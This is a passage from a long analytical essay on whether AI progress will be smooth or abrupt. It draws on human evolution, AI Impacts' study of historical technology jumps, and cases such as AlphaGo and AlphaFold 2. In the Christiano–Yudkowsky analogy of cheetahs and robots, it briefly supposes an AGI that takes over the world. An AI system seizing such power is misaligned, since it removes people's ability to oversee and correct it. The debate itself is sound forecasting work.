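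AI developers, by contrast, care about usefulness from the start and keep whatever improves it. Christiano argued that a technology usually improves smoothly in the ways people are working on, but can change abruptly in others. So he expected AI's usefulness to rise smoothly, even though usefulness had jumped in evolution.

He also claimed that his explanation limits how much anyone can learn from the human case. Suppose intelligence improves smoothly whenever something selects for it, and let *p* be the probability that evolution would still produce a leap because it was selecting for something else. Observing the leap can then multiply the odds that intelligence comes in leaps by at most 1/*p*, which is a factor of two if *p* is one half and ten if *p* is one tenth.

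Yudkowsky replied that theories which explain away the few awkward facts often have low prior probabilities. In other words, he thought *p* was small. Neither gave a number, so the limit doesn't settle much, but it shows what they would have to estimate.

### A leap in the space of designs

In Yudkowsky and Christiano, Yudkowsky accepted that progress towards generality should look somewhat different when people are aiming for it. But he argued that evolution, whatever it was selecting for, made modest changes to a mind like a chimpanzee's and produced one that could build nuclear plants. Natural selection adds genes slowly, so many new abilities must have come from fairly few changes. He concluded that there are places in the space of possible minds where "you move a bump and get a lump of capability".

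He also had a different explanation of why chimpanzees are useless at engineering. Building a nuclear plant requires physics, chemistry and metallurgy, and no animal evolved in an environment that rewarded skill in any of them. Natural selection therefore could not have produced those skills one by one, and could only have produced a mind general enough to learn them all. In his view chimpanzees fail because they lack this generality, which his core of generality is meant to explain. He pointed out that no nonhuman primate can drive a car even with ten times as many accidents as a person.

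Yudkowsky called Christiano's reply an argument from ignorance because it assumed smooth progress by default. He wanted Christiano to say which curves relating effort to results had produced the leap in human evolution, and how those same curves would combine when people build AI.

Yudkowsky is right that a difference between two cases doesn't make smooth progress likely in the new one. If the fourth premise holds, the human case is good evidence that such a leap is possible. But Christiano only needs to show that developers will build other very useful systems first, and the human case is weak evidence about that. Yudkowsky allowed that people might build "things other than humans first" and that these might be around for a few years. He also thought systems like GPT-3 were following a path somewhat closer to the one Christiano described. Systems of that kind have since become by far the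 largest line of AI research.

The comparison is also weak evidence about how easily AI developers will make a similar leap. One commenter suggested that evolution may have needed an extraordinarily lucky combination of mutations. Only a species that had made the leap could discuss it, however unlikely the leap was, so our having made it doesn't show that it was easy.

### Does a bigger brain explain it?

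The simplest version of the argument is that if tripling the size of the brain turned an ape into a human, tripling the computing power behind an AI might have a similar effect. Developers can triple computing power in about a year.

The biology partly supports this. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a chimpanzee's about 28 billion, and the human number is roughly what is expected for a primate brain of that size. A standard primate brain may therefore have become much more capable just by getting bigger.

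But the leap seems less abrupt when more species are compared. Christiano preferred to look at how abilities changed with each tenfold increase in brain size, going roughly from insects to small fish, lizards, rats, crows, primates and humans. An ant has about 250,000 neurons, a frog 16 million and a dog over 2 billion. Abilities rise fairly steadily along this series, and a human brain is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's. Neuron counts are a crude guide, though. An African elephant has about three times as many neurons as a person, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement.

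So individual intelligence seems to increase fairly smoothly with brain size across species, while power over the world jumps between chimpanzees and humans. This suggests that something other than brain size caused the jump, and the main candidate is culture.

### Would a better designer have found culture sooner?

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), Ngo examined Christiano's answer because he thought such an influential argument had received too little scrutiny. He focused on the ability to accumulate culture, since almost all intellectual work builds on what other people have learned. Christiano's argument holds only if simple changes would have made chimpanzees or other animals much better at accumulating culture, and if AI developers will continually pursue every simple but powerful change to their systems. Ngo gave the first condition a probability of 50% and the second 30%.

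Chimpanzees have good memories and read each other's emotions well, but they are poor at imitation and teaching and have no language. Parrots can pronounce words and have no language either. Ngo considered three explanations:

| Why other animals have so little culture | Ngo's probability that this is the main reason | What it would suggest about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Culture isn't very useful until a species' other mental skills are near human level. | 40% | Usefulness could rise abruptly. |
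| Culture would be useful, but natural selection doesn't directly favour it. | 45% | Developers who aim for usefulness could avoid the leap. |
| Cultural skills are too complex to evolve before the other skills. | 15% | An AI could gain important skills quickly once it has the ones they depend on. |

To support the idea that culture's benefits come late, Ngo cited research by Lewis and Laland on how accurately animals copy one another. If each animal copies a skill correctly with probability *p*, the skill passes through an average of 1/(1 − *p*) animals before it dies out. That is 10 animals at 90% accuracy, 20 at 95% and 100 at 99%. Small improvements in memory or attention can therefore make culture last much longer.

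A reader objected that this applies to each skill separately. Catching a fish is easier to copy than building a house, so the number of skills a species can preserve might still grow gradually. Ngo agreed that the argument wasn't conclusive, but pointed out that advanced skills often depend on simpler ones. If a skill requires ten others, an animal that copies each with 90% accuracy gets all ten right 35% of the time, and one with 95% accuracy does so 60% of the time. This dependence makes the number of skills rise more steeply as copying improves, but still not in a jump.

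The explanation that best fits Christiano's argument is that natural selection failed to produce culture even though it would have been useful. This could have happened because language is useless to a speaker without a listener, and a listener risks being lied to. But many animals help their relatives despite similar problems, so Ngo found it hard to see why simple culture would never have emerged if it was so useful. He still gave this explanation the highest probability, because he could imagine people breeding chimpanzees with useful cultural skills within a few thousand years.

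### Could developers make the same mistake?

Ngo thought AI researchers might well overlook something as important as culture. Their field dismissed neural networks for years after Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert criticised them in the book *Perceptrons*. He doubted that anyone who had never seen cultural learning would have predicted how much it could do for chimpanzees. AI researchers can at least look to humans for ideas, but they understand very little about how human intelligence works.

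Christiano could answer that researchers in other fields overlook things too, and their discoveries rarely cause jumps. Ngo gave several reasons to think AI is different. Computing power keeps growing while researchers wait for an idea, so an idea that makes better use of computing power will have a larger effect the later it comes. But if computing power can substitute for ideas, its steady growth will make progress smoother. Ngo guessed that computing power had substituted for ideas when researchers built knowledge of particular subjects into their programs, and that this was changing as they turned to general methods. He suggested comparing AI with fields that depend on a resource whose price is falling exponentially, such as those that use DNA sequencing.

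His best reason is that developers may be unable to aim at usefulness directly. They train a neural network on tasks they can measure, rather than designing its abilities one by one, and hope that the resulting skills carry over to other work, as OpenAI did with GPT-3. Evolution produced humans capable of spaceflight in much the same way, by selecting for something else. If AI gains its most important abilities as side effects of training, the contrast between developers and evolution is much weaker than Christiano claimed.

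But developers still choose which systems to keep based on the systems' abilities, and they can change the training when the results disappoint. Ngo also noted a reason to expect smoother progress in AI than in nature. People can fill the gaps in an AI's abilities, so it can be valuable while it is bad at much of a job, whereas a wild animal has to do everything for itself.

One reader thought that Ngo, given his own probabilities, should have moved much further towards Yudkowsky's view. If the two answers are independent, the chance that both are yes is 0.5 × 0.3, or 15%, so Christiano's reply fails with 85% probability. Ngo answered that he was criticising a reply to one piece of evidence for one claim about takeoff, and that with each of these steps he became less sure they were discussing the right thing. This is a good reason for caution, but both sides treated the comparison as important,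 so refuting the reply to it should shift Ngo's view at least somewhat.

Another reader said Ngo's question about chimpanzees was badly put, because simple changes must have existed for humans to evolve, and their existence seems to support Yudkowsky. Ngo explained that he meant changes that moderate selection for culture could produce in about 100,000 years. He also asked what would happen if someone bred monkeys for progress towards a technological civilisation. The reader thought the monkeys would progress much more smoothly than humans had, while Ngo leaned slightly towards the opposite view.

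The same reader compared evolution to a student who spends years on physics and then picks up abstract algebra very quickly. The improvement is sudden only because the student had been trying to learn something else. On this account, even if developers had no more foresight than evolution, progress would be smooth as long as they judged each system by its usefulness. Ngo replied that developers might spend a long time looking in the wrong direction while unused computing power piled up.

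This is a clearer version of Christiano's argument than his own, but it works only if each step towards the decisive ability is useful by itself. If the ability is useful only when nearly complete, selecting for usefulness will miss it just as selecting for fitness did.

### Culture as a cause peculiar to evolution

Some direct evidence suggests that humans differ from other apes most in culture. In 2007, a team from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology reported giving the same tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. On tasks about space, quantities and causes, the children and the chimpanzees each got about 68% right. On social tasks, such as learning a solution by watching someone else, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half as many. The experimenters were human, which may have helped the children, but the children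 still did about the same as the chimpanzees on the physical tasks.

The historical record also weakens the fourth premise. People had roughly modern brains at least 100,000 years ago but began farming only about 10,000 years ago, so most of the growth in human power came after the brain had stopped changing much. This doesn't refute the premise, because something about human brains made culture possible. One commenter noted that general reasoning and the capacity for culture seem to have appeared at about the same time, which is an odd coincidence if culture alone explains the leap.

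In 2023, an alignment researcher argued that the leap had a cause that does not exist in AI development. Nearly everything an animal learns is lost when it dies, because only its genes pass to the next generation. Culture lets people pass on some of what they learn, which removes an enormous bottleneck.

For his rough calculation, he assumes that a brain makes two small adjustments per second. That is about 1.2 billion over a 20-year generation, during which evolution makes one. Even if only one part in 10,000 of what people learn is passed on, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as the genome. The exact number means little, because he counts one adjustment to a brain as worth about as much as one step of evolution, but the gap is so large that even a big error would not change the conclusion.

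Developers have never worked under this bottleneck. They put most of their computing power into training a single large model, rather than creating millions of AI systems, training each one for a lifetime, deleting them all and then slightly altering the design. Language models also learn from humanity's accumulated writing from the beginning, so culture will not suddenly become available to them later.

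Ngo had raised a similar point with Yudkowsky in 2021, saying that the sudden cultural shift behind the human leap would be absent when people train AI. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that AI would have other factors that humans lacked. Developers can give an AI more hardware, while people can't join their brains together or add more brain when they need it. This may be a good reason to expect a sudden takeoff, but it is an argument about computers that gets little support from the history of apes.

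The 2023 argument also has a weak point. A language model can learn a lot during a conversation, but it normally loses that knowledge when the conversation ends, unless its developers use the record for further training. An AI that kept what every copy of it learned would escape a bottleneck similar to the one that culture removed. The gain would probably be smaller than the gain from culture, because developers already pass on some of this knowledge whenever they train a new model. The researcher himself thought that AI that seeks out its own training data or helps with AI research could cause a fast takeoff, but he expected a less abrupt change than the one in human history.

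Yudkowsky and Soares still appealed to the comparison in 2025, and they listed the ability to keep learning as one of the pieces AI might be missing. The point about language models applies less to the brain-like AI in Byrnes's forecast, because that AI would have to reach human understanding on its own. But its developers could let it read the same books, giving it access to culture long before it was as capable as a person.

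### Cheetahs and robots

Christiano and Yudkowsky returned to human evolution in a recorded conversation in November 2021. Yudkowsky remarked that, on the surface, human evolution looks like one corporation winning the whole race to AGI with no competitors. Christiano said there had been competitors, "tens of millions of years behind". He agreed that human evolution resembled Yudkowsky's forecast more than his own, but thought it was a poor guide to who would control AI, because companies can pool their money and hire thousands of people to work on one project, which species cannot do.

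Yudkowsky then introduced G, his name for what brains produce, and the investor who backs cheetahs because humans are slow. It took the two men some time to agree on what stood for what:

| In evolution | In AI |
|---|---|
| Natural selection makes cheetahs faster. | Engineers make robots more profitable. |
| Natural selection makes hominids smarter. | Developers make AGI more powerful. |
| An owner of cheetahs would not copy humans, who run slowly. | Robot makers don't copy AGI projects, whose systems are poor robots. |
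| Humans finally build cars. | AGI finally makes more profitable robots. |

Christiano suggested numbering the human ancestors H(1), H(2) and so on, up to H(*n*), which builds cars. The AI systems form a matching series, in which AGI(*n*) takes over the world. Yudkowsky said that if AI followed the pattern exactly, AGI(*n*) would become able to build more profitable robots only an hour before it could take over. He didn't consider this the most likely outcome, but he pointed out that the equivalent had happened in evolution.

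Christiano and Yudkowsky agreed about the analogy up to this point, but disagreed about the difference between being a better robot and replacing the people who design robots. A human who outruns a cheetah corresponds to an AI that works as a better robot, but nothing in the analogy corresponds to an AI that replaces the designers. Christiano wanted to know when AI would start to replace them, and whether that would be one hour or two years before an AI could take over. Yudkowsky thought the world would be about to end by then anyway.

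Yudkowsky asked why Christiano didn't care when AI would become a better robot, since profits from robots would bring in the investment that Christiano's forecast required. Christiano replied that such profits would be enough but weren't necessary, because AI that sped up research would attract that investment by itself. He also expected AI to make very profitable robots.

A reader of the transcript pointed out that people spent enormous amounts on speed long before they built cars, by breeding horses. A horse can't catch a cheetah in a sprint, but the example supports Christiano's position. People used their intelligence to improve other animals thousands of years before they built anything faster than a cheetah, so G was valuable well before there was enough of it to outpace one.

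Even for physical tasks, Christiano doubted that G becomes useful only late. He thought human brains control bodies far better than other animals' brains do. Yudkowsky replied that fighting a chimpanzee or an elephant unarmed is well known to be dangerous. Christiano answered that chimpanzees have brains almost as good as ours by animal standards, and that elephants are dangerous for reasons other than their brains. He expected a human brain adapted to an elephant's body to defeat ordinary elephants without tools.

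Yudkowsky found this view strange and wondered whether it was a crux. Christiano said it partly was. He thought that if the brain that does research is similar to the brain that operates a body well, AGI should be close to the ordinary AI that companies already sell. Learning that he was wrong would move him toward Yudkowsky's view of the world, but wouldn't by itself persuade him of a fast takeoff. He predicted that experts on animal intelligence who weren't biased in favour of animals would say human brains are much better at dexterity and movement. He had talked a little with bird experts, though, and they often resisted the idea that humans are special.

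Language models have since become useful to programmers while robots still struggled with most manual work, so the two kinds of skill may be less closely related than Christiano thought. But this also fits poorly with Yudkowsky's expectation that the general ability would be worth little until very late. He can reply that language models contain hardly any G. In that case, though, people can build very valuable AI without it, and we can't tell from the story of the cheetahs how long they could continue before anyone needed G.

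## Sudden jumps in the history of technology: the AI Impacts study

Human evolution is a single case, so it can't show how often leaps happen. AI Impacts therefore studied the history of technology, which has many cases. By February 2018 its researchers had verified only around five large jumps. In *Discontinuous progress in history* (2020), Grace reported ten.

### Turning a jump into years

The researchers asked for examples on Facebook and Quora, offered a bounty for them on their website, and searched Google Images for graphs that rise abruptly. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they collected around ninety suggestions and had not finished investigating about fifty of them by the end of 2019.

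They then had to decide what to measure. A new cotton gin, for example, might increase the amount of cotton a worker can clean in a day, lower the cost of cleaning it or reduce injuries. The researchers preferred measures that seemed likely to show a jump and for which they could find data. As in 2018, they left out measures that nobody cares about.

For each new record, the researchers estimated how fast the measure had been improving until then, usually assuming either linear or constant percentage growth. They calculated how many years of progress at that rate the new record represented, then subtracted the years that had actually passed.

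Superconductors, materials that conduct electricity without resistance when cold enough, provide a good example of a sudden jump. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature*, the highest temperature at which any known material was superconducting rose from about 4 kelvin in 1911 to 35 in 1986, or 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new material reached 93 kelvin. That gain of 58 kelvin equals about 141 years of progress at the earlier rate but took only one year, so the jump is 140 years.

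Because the study subtracts the years since the previous record, a century's progress made at once after a century of none does not count as a jump. The researchers called a jump moderate if it was worth 10 to 100 years and large if it was worth more. They called it robust if one of them judged the earlier trend clear enough that the new record lay well outside any plausible continuation. They measured 39 large jumps and considered 14 of them robust. Those 14 came from ten events, because one event can cause jumps in several measures.

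### The ten large jumps

Grace's post gives the number of trends as 37, although its summary and AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), the project's main page, both give 38. These are the ten events, with the size of each jump rounded:

| Event | Year | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | 8,500 |
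| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,100 |
| The steamship *Great Eastern* | 1858 | Size of the largest ship | 400 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,300 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Greatest altitude of a man-made object | 230 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of passengers and weapons across the Atlantic | 350 |
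| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | 130 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of weapons across the Atlantic | 500 |
| Yttrium barium copper oxide | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

Five more events, including the Eiffel Tower and the Burj Khalifa, caused robust jumps of 10 to 100 years. Another 48 beat their trends by at least ten years, but the trends were too short or too noisy for this to be very surprising. Grace expected further work to correct many details, but she would have been surprised if the list of ten gained or lost more than three entries.

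Several famous inventions are missing from the study's list of sudden jumps. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, which were already falling quickly before doctors used it widely. It doesn't seem to have been much more effective than the previous drug, though it was far less unpleasant to take. The researchers also found that the printing press mainly started a period of faster growth rather than a sudden jump.

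Some events on the list had little practical importance. Isambard Kingdom Brunel's *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but its owners never filled its holds and ran it at a loss for years. The German army built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians by shelling the city from 75 miles away, but the gun was too inaccurate to hit smaller targets. In both cases the builders pushed one quality to an extreme and sacrificed others.

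The superconductor surprised physicists, who had understood a theory from 1957 to rule out superconductors above about 30 kelvin. In 1986 two researchers tried ceramics instead of metal alloys and reached 35 kelvin, and other laboratories quickly found better ceramics. The record then rose by 5.7 kelvin a year, about fourteen times as fast as before. A worse version did come first, as Christiano could point out, but only a year before the big jump.

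### Crossing the Atlantic

Four of the ten events concern the Atlantic. Before 1858, a message took more than a week to cross by ship. The first telegraph cable carried a 98-word message in 16 hours, and failed after about a month. The cable was a very large jump in speed for short messages but may not have been one for long messages, since a ship would have been faster for anything over about 1,400 words.

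Aeroplanes caused a sudden jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic because they had become much faster than ships before they could fly that far. The fastest liner of 1909 averaged 26 knots, and liners had been gaining about 0.2 knots a year since 1841. In 1919 John Alcock and Arthur Brown flew across at an average of 106 knots. If the Wright Flyer had been able to cross in 1903, it would have been only about six years ahead of the ships' trend. But it had nowhere near enough range, and aeroplanes got faster for sixteen years without affecting the record.

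The first intercontinental missile follows the same pattern. A ballistic missile coasts for most of its flight, so by Grace's estimate it has to travel at about 7,000 knots to cross the ocean, compared with the previous record of 288 knots. She notes that someone watching the speed of rockets could have predicted this jump, because any rocket with enough range would be far faster than an aeroplane.

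Progress was much smoother between these changes of method. Only one steamship record from 1841 to 1909 was as much as ten years ahead of its trend, and the largest jump in passenger speed after 1919 was 25 years. AI Impacts notes that shipping lines competed for the speed record while hardly anyone in aviation seems to have tried for it, which is weak evidence that jumps happen where people pay less attention. But the shipping lines' efforts did not prevent the largest jump, because it came from a different technology. That first flight had little effect on ordinary travellers, though, and airlines did not begin regular transatlantic passenger flights by aeroplane until 1939.

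### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons are the most important case, because the jump was very large and changed the world within a few years. Early gunpowder had about half the power of TNT by weight. By 1942 the best explosive had 1.85 times the power of TNT, so explosive power had doubled about every 600 years. Fat Man, the bomb dropped on Nagasaki, had about 4,500 times the power of TNT by weight. That is roughly 2,400 times the previous record, or just over eleven doublings, which would have taken about 6,800 years at the old rate.

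The jump disappears if the measure is cost. In AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives*, the researchers estimate in 2014 dollars what it cost to produce explosions equal to one ton of TNT:

| Explosive | Cost per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| Ammonium nitrate, 1920 | $5,600 |
| TNT, 1920 | $10,500 |
| Early nuclear bombs, production cost only | $16,800 |
| Early nuclear bombs, including development | $111,000 |

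The comparison is rough because the figures for conventional explosives leave out the rest of the bomb, but it shows no sign of a sudden gain in value for money. This fits Grace's suggestion, in AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, that people search hardest for ways to improve what they care about most, and usually find many small improvements.

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano reached a similar view of the costs. He estimated that the atomic bombs of the Second World War killed people about as cheaply as firebombing, even counting the cost of the Manhattan Project, and that by 1950 nuclear weapons could do so for about a tenth of the cost. But he thought a four-year lead in nuclear weapons would have been decisive, and he knew of no other technology for which such a short lead would be enough.

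Readers raised two opposing objections to this. Some pointed out that the United States had a lead of four years and a month, from July 1945 to August 1949, and did not use it to dominate the Soviet Union. It had fewer than a hundred bombs as late as 1948, and slow aircraft to carry them. Others thought cost per ton of TNT was the wrong measure, because a single aircraft could now destroy a city, which had previously taken a whole campaign. The second objection is a good one, because governments cared about how quickly they could destroy cities, and on that measure the bomb was a leap.

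The gap in energy between chemical and nuclear reactions explains much of the jump. People could also have started investing earlier, but they didn't because even physicists generally thought such weapons were impossible until a few years before the first bomb. AI Impacts concludes that people discovered the possibility only after it was already worth paying for. Nuclear weapons are thus an exception to the researchers' 2018 argument that manufacturers see a valuable threshold coming and spend money to reach it early.

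Rick Korzekwa, who worked on the study, later suggested another cause of sudden jumps. In *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, he writes that the first version of an invention is almost always terrible. The first laser was barely useful, because its builders could experiment cheaply and didn't need to make it practical. The Manhattan Project worked in secret with extremely scarce materials, and Korzekwa valued the uranium in the Hiroshima bomb at about a billion dollars, so its scientists had a strong reason to solve the practical problems before testing anything. If he is right, AI is more likely to jump when each attempt is very expensive, though AI developers can usually try their ideas on small models first.

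Grace (2015) points out in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity* that Yudkowsky's own nuclear analogy compared self-improving AI to a nuclear pile, which goes quickly from almost inert to extremely reactive as people add material. That is a claim about what happens inside a single system, so the record of explosives doesn't test it.

### Drawing a base rate

Grace concluded that large jumps were more common than she had thought, "though still not that common". About 32% of the trends contained at least one large, robust jump. The average trend had 0.001 such jumps a year, and on average they made up 14% of a trend's total progress.

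These figures give very different odds for AI. At 0.001 a year, the chance of a large jump during a particular 20-year period is about 2%. If 14% of progress comes in large jumps, a level of ability chosen at random has about a 14% chance of falling inside one. The second figure is more relevant to the dispute, which is about whether AI will jump past a particular level, such as human level, whenever that happens.

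Both figures are probably too high for technology in general, because the researchers looked for trends that might contain jumps. AI Impacts describes its results as a loose upper bound for similar trends. However, the researchers often examined only part of a trend's history and may have missed jumps in the rest, which would bias the figures downward.

The results also depend on the shape of the trend. The researchers had no full record of the largest ships, so they compared the *Great Eastern* with British warships. The ship was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead of a hyperbolic one, which fit the warship data better. A hyperbolic trend grows faster and faster, approaching infinity at a particular date, in this case the late 1860s.

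Measuring jumps in years of progress is a problem for fast-moving fields, as a reader pointed out. Suppose the cost of a given level of AI performance falls to a third every year. A hundredfold improvement overnight would equal only about four years of progress, too little to count as even a moderate jump. A ten-year jump would require a 59,000-fold improvement. So the study's measure could miss a change in AI abrupt enough to support Yudkowsky's view.

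People who expect continuity can argue from the study that usefulness improves smoothly even when particular features don't. The researchers sorted the trends by what each measured, and 32 of the 39 large jumps were in features of products, such as the size of a ship, that are desirable but not the main purpose. Six trends measured how well a product did its main job, and none had a large jump. Three came close to measuring overall value for cost and had no jumps at all, although Grace warned that these were especially hard to measure.

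However, this support is weaker than it looks. Christiano's argument depends most on the claim that jumps are less likely when more people are working directly on a measure, and Grace listed this among her open questions. Nuclear weapons and intercontinental missiles also came from some of the largest research programmes of their time. Those programmes began or grew rapidly shortly before the jumps, so a continuity theorist could attribute the jumps to the sudden rise in spending, but spending on AI could also rise suddenly.

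Critics consider ten jumps of more than a century's progress in fewer than forty trends a lot. One reader who returned to the study two years later was surprised to find so many, having remembered it as showing that jumps hardly ever happen, except perhaps for nuclear weapons. The rate of progress also changed sharply in 15 trends, and in 14 of those a sharp change coincided with a jump. Grace had checked this only quickly, but it suggests that a jump is often the start of faster growth, which should worry people who expect smooth progress.

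The forecaster Nuño Sempere, who had examined ship sizes and the time it takes to travel around the world for *Discontinuous Progress*, later made an independent check. He surveyed technologies more generally, without searching for sudden ones, and estimated that 24% had a big jump at some point in their history. This is close to AI Impacts' 32%, so its researchers' choice of cases may have distorted the result less than one would expect. But Sempere judged whole technologies by eye, whereas AI Impacts measured particular trends. Grace's list of questions for future work includes what a more random sample of trends would look like.

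### The 2021 conversation on gradualism

In September 2021, the participants in the MIRI debates discussed what the history of sudden jumps in technology has to do with AI. Bensinger was confused by the connection. He saw no reason why bridges should be longer in a world where some undiscovered method lets a computer do science as well as a person without enormous computing power. Yudkowsky strongly agreed, and compared the gradualists to observers at the dawn of humanity who measure how high various species fly to estimate whether one will ever leave the atmosphere.

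Cotra answered that nobody was claiming bridges resemble minds. The study examines how often an innovation greatly improves a technology that people are already putting a lot of resources into improving. Shulman added that good ideas seem to be spread thinly enough for progress to average out when thousands or millions of people contribute, as it has in computer science so far. He thought it would be a "separate, additional miracle" if a new method produced an unprecedented jump just as AI began to speed up its own development.

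Cotra and Shulman's answer makes the study relevant because the answer is about how people make discoveries rather than how intelligence works. It also limits what the study can show, because trends in crowded fields are the wrong comparison if AGI depends on a neglected idea, as Yudkowsky expected.

Bensinger and Rohin Shah tested their reasoning on the atomic bomb. They imagined an alien announcing in 1800 that new physics would one day let people build bombs able to destroy a city, and asked how likely the first such bomb would be to destroy the whole Earth. Bensinger thought the history of boats and buildings was almost irrelevant, since the answer depends on physics. Shah would have started from the record of past technologies. If one in twenty had a comparably extreme effect, he would begin at about 5% and then adjust because the physics was entirely new.

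For AI, Shah also started at about 5%, but he saw no equivalent of new physics. He thought general intelligence was probably the same kind of thing that neural networks already do, and he believed Yudkowsky saw it as something different. Bensinger replied that humans are a known example of general intelligence and that they took over the world. He argued that once people know they are building something like that, they can learn very little from the average impact of past inventions.

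After MIRI published the transcript, Sempere offered his 24% as a starting point, and Shah went through the inventions behind that figure. Shah admitted he knew little about most of them. He accepted nuclear weapons and printing as jumps and thought aluminium was probably one, though he doubted that many people were trying to improve how books were made before the printing press, when Europe produced only about 50,000 manuscripts a year. Oil consumption may have jumped, but he thought the relevant question was whether people's ability to heat their homes or travel long distances had jumped too. He rejected the modern type of transistor because it was at first slower and less reliable than its rival. Another commenter added that the growth in computing per dollar hardly changed when this transistor appeared in 1959.

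Shah then gave reasons to put the probability for AI well below 24%. A jump at some point in a field's history is much more likely than one around human-level ability. Many people had worked on AI for sixty years, so he expected them to have found most of the easy gains. He also thought people could often have predicted past jumps, as with spaceflight, and he knew of nothing that should cause one in AI. Finally, the jump Yudkowsky described would be far larger than most on Sempere's list.

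These are good reasons if AGI comes from improving the systems people already have. But before 1919, someone who had studied only steamships would have had similar reasons to expect no jump in the speed of Atlantic crossings.

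## Has AI progress itself been smooth

AI Impacts hadn't looked closely for jumps in recent AI progress when it published its 2018 page, so in 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky mostly argued from individual cases.

### Go

DeepMind's AlphaGo program beat the European Go champion Fan Hui in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, in March 2016. Its 2017 successor, AlphaGo Zero, learned only by playing against itself and was far stronger. (Christiano called it AlphaZero, the name of a later version that also learned chess.) Yudkowsky remembered the win over Fan Hui as the biggest shock. In Christiano, Cotra and Yudkowsky, a record of conversations from September 2021, Christiano tried to work out how far above trend these programs were.

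Go players measure differences in strength in stones, the head start a weaker player needs for an even game. Christiano estimated that programs improved by about one stone a year from 1980 to 2015 and reached the level of a strong amateur in 2012. The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui about four years later was four or five stones stronger, which is close to the trend, and one of those stones came from extra computing power during play. It was still one or two stones weaker than the best humans. At one stone a year, programs would have caught up with them between about 2017 and 2019, but AlphaGo did so in 2016.

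AlphaGo Zero is harder to reconcile with smooth progress. Christiano first estimated that it was about five years ahead of the trend, then recalculated using Elo points, the rating system used in chess. Programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and AlphaGo Zero was about 3,200 points above the 2012 programs, so it represented 16 years of progress in five. Better hardware explained at least two of the 11 extra years, and programs that play themselves tend to end up with inflated ratings. Christiano still ended up guessing that it was about ten years ahead, which is the minimum for AI Impacts to classify a jump as moderate.

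These figures plot strength against time. Christiano attributed about three of AlphaGo Zero's seven to ten surplus stones to computing power, so the jump is smaller when strength is plotted against computing power instead. It might disappear if strength were plotted against spending. Crazy Stone, one of the strongest programs before AlphaGo, was mainly the work of one programmer, Rémi Coulom, whereas AlphaGo's first paper has 20 authors, who could use Google's computers. Christiano argued that DeepMind could make so much progress because hardly anyone had invested in Go before.

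A sudden rise in investment may explain a leap in progress, but anyone watching still sees a leap. Christiano agreed that if AI's improvement of AI followed the same pattern as AlphaZero, it would happen "extremely fast". He didn't expect this, since he thought AI would be a far more crowded field than Go.

Yudkowsky suspected that somebody had chosen stones as the measure of Go strength afterwards, to make the result look predictable. Christiano replied that the graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo. Yudkowsky's better objection was that he didn't recall anyone in the field announcing, a year before AlphaGo, that programs were about to beat the professionals. He asked whether Christiano had said so publicly. The trend would have given roughly the right answer, but that is less impressive if nobody used it to make a forecast.

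### GPT-3 and AlphaFold 2

Yudkowsky also asked how Christiano would measure the progress from GPT-2 to GPT-3, and whether any such measure would capture the change that people felt. Christiano answered that it was a lot of progress for a lot more money, about 100 times as much, and that GPT-3 was "still really dumb".

GPT-3 had over 100 times as many parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, as GPT-2. Its errors in predicting the next word fell roughly as much as results from smaller models had suggested. Some skills appeared much more abruptly. OpenAI reported that a version with 13 billion parameters got about half of two-digit additions right, while the full version, with 175 billion, got practically all of them right. But OpenAI trained no models between those sizes, so the abruptness partly reflects which models it chose to train.

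Christiano thought deep learning was turning into an ordinary industry, where each new idea helps about as much as a modest increase in model size. He guessed that if researchers kept tuning the LSTM, an older network design, it would be only about three times less efficient than the transformer, the design behind GPT-3.

AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, fits this picture less well. Researchers have compared their methods every two years since 1994 in a contest called CASP, which scores predictions from 0 to 100. On the hardest proteins, the best team's median score was around 40 or lower for a decade up to 2016. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored 87 in 2020. If the trend from 2016 to 2018 is extended, AlphaFold 2 arrived about one year early. If the nearly flat trend of the decade before 2016 is extended instead, it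 arrived an absurdly large number of years early.

Neglect is a less plausible explanation here than it was for Go, because the problem was famous and about a hundred groups entered the 2020 contest. Computing power doesn't explain much either, since DeepMind trained the system in a few weeks on a modest number of chips. This makes AlphaFold 2 probably the best of the well-known cases for Yudkowsky's view. But most of the competitors were academic groups that couldn't assemble an engineering team like DeepMind's, and one of them published a method approaching AlphaFold 2's accuracy within a year.

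### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a much clearer case against smooth progress. EfficientZero, a program from a university team, had learned to play Atari games from about two hours of play per game. It built on DeepMind's MuZero, which had trained on 200 million frames of video. In Christiano and Yudkowsky, he described the result, if true, as "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" of present-day AI. He regarded this line of research as the closest to AGI and thought DeepMind had worked hard on it.

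They first had to decide how big the improvement was. *EfficientZero*, an explanatory online essay, says the program reached 116% of median human performance, compared with about 41% for the previous best. Yudkowsky thought ratios of scores were meaningless. He wanted to know how much more play the older program would have needed to reach the same score. The raw figures were consistent with up to 2,000 times as much. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, extended a line on a graph in the paper and estimated about four times as much. Yudkowsky emailed the first author, who replied that the team had not tested this because the runs would be too expensive.

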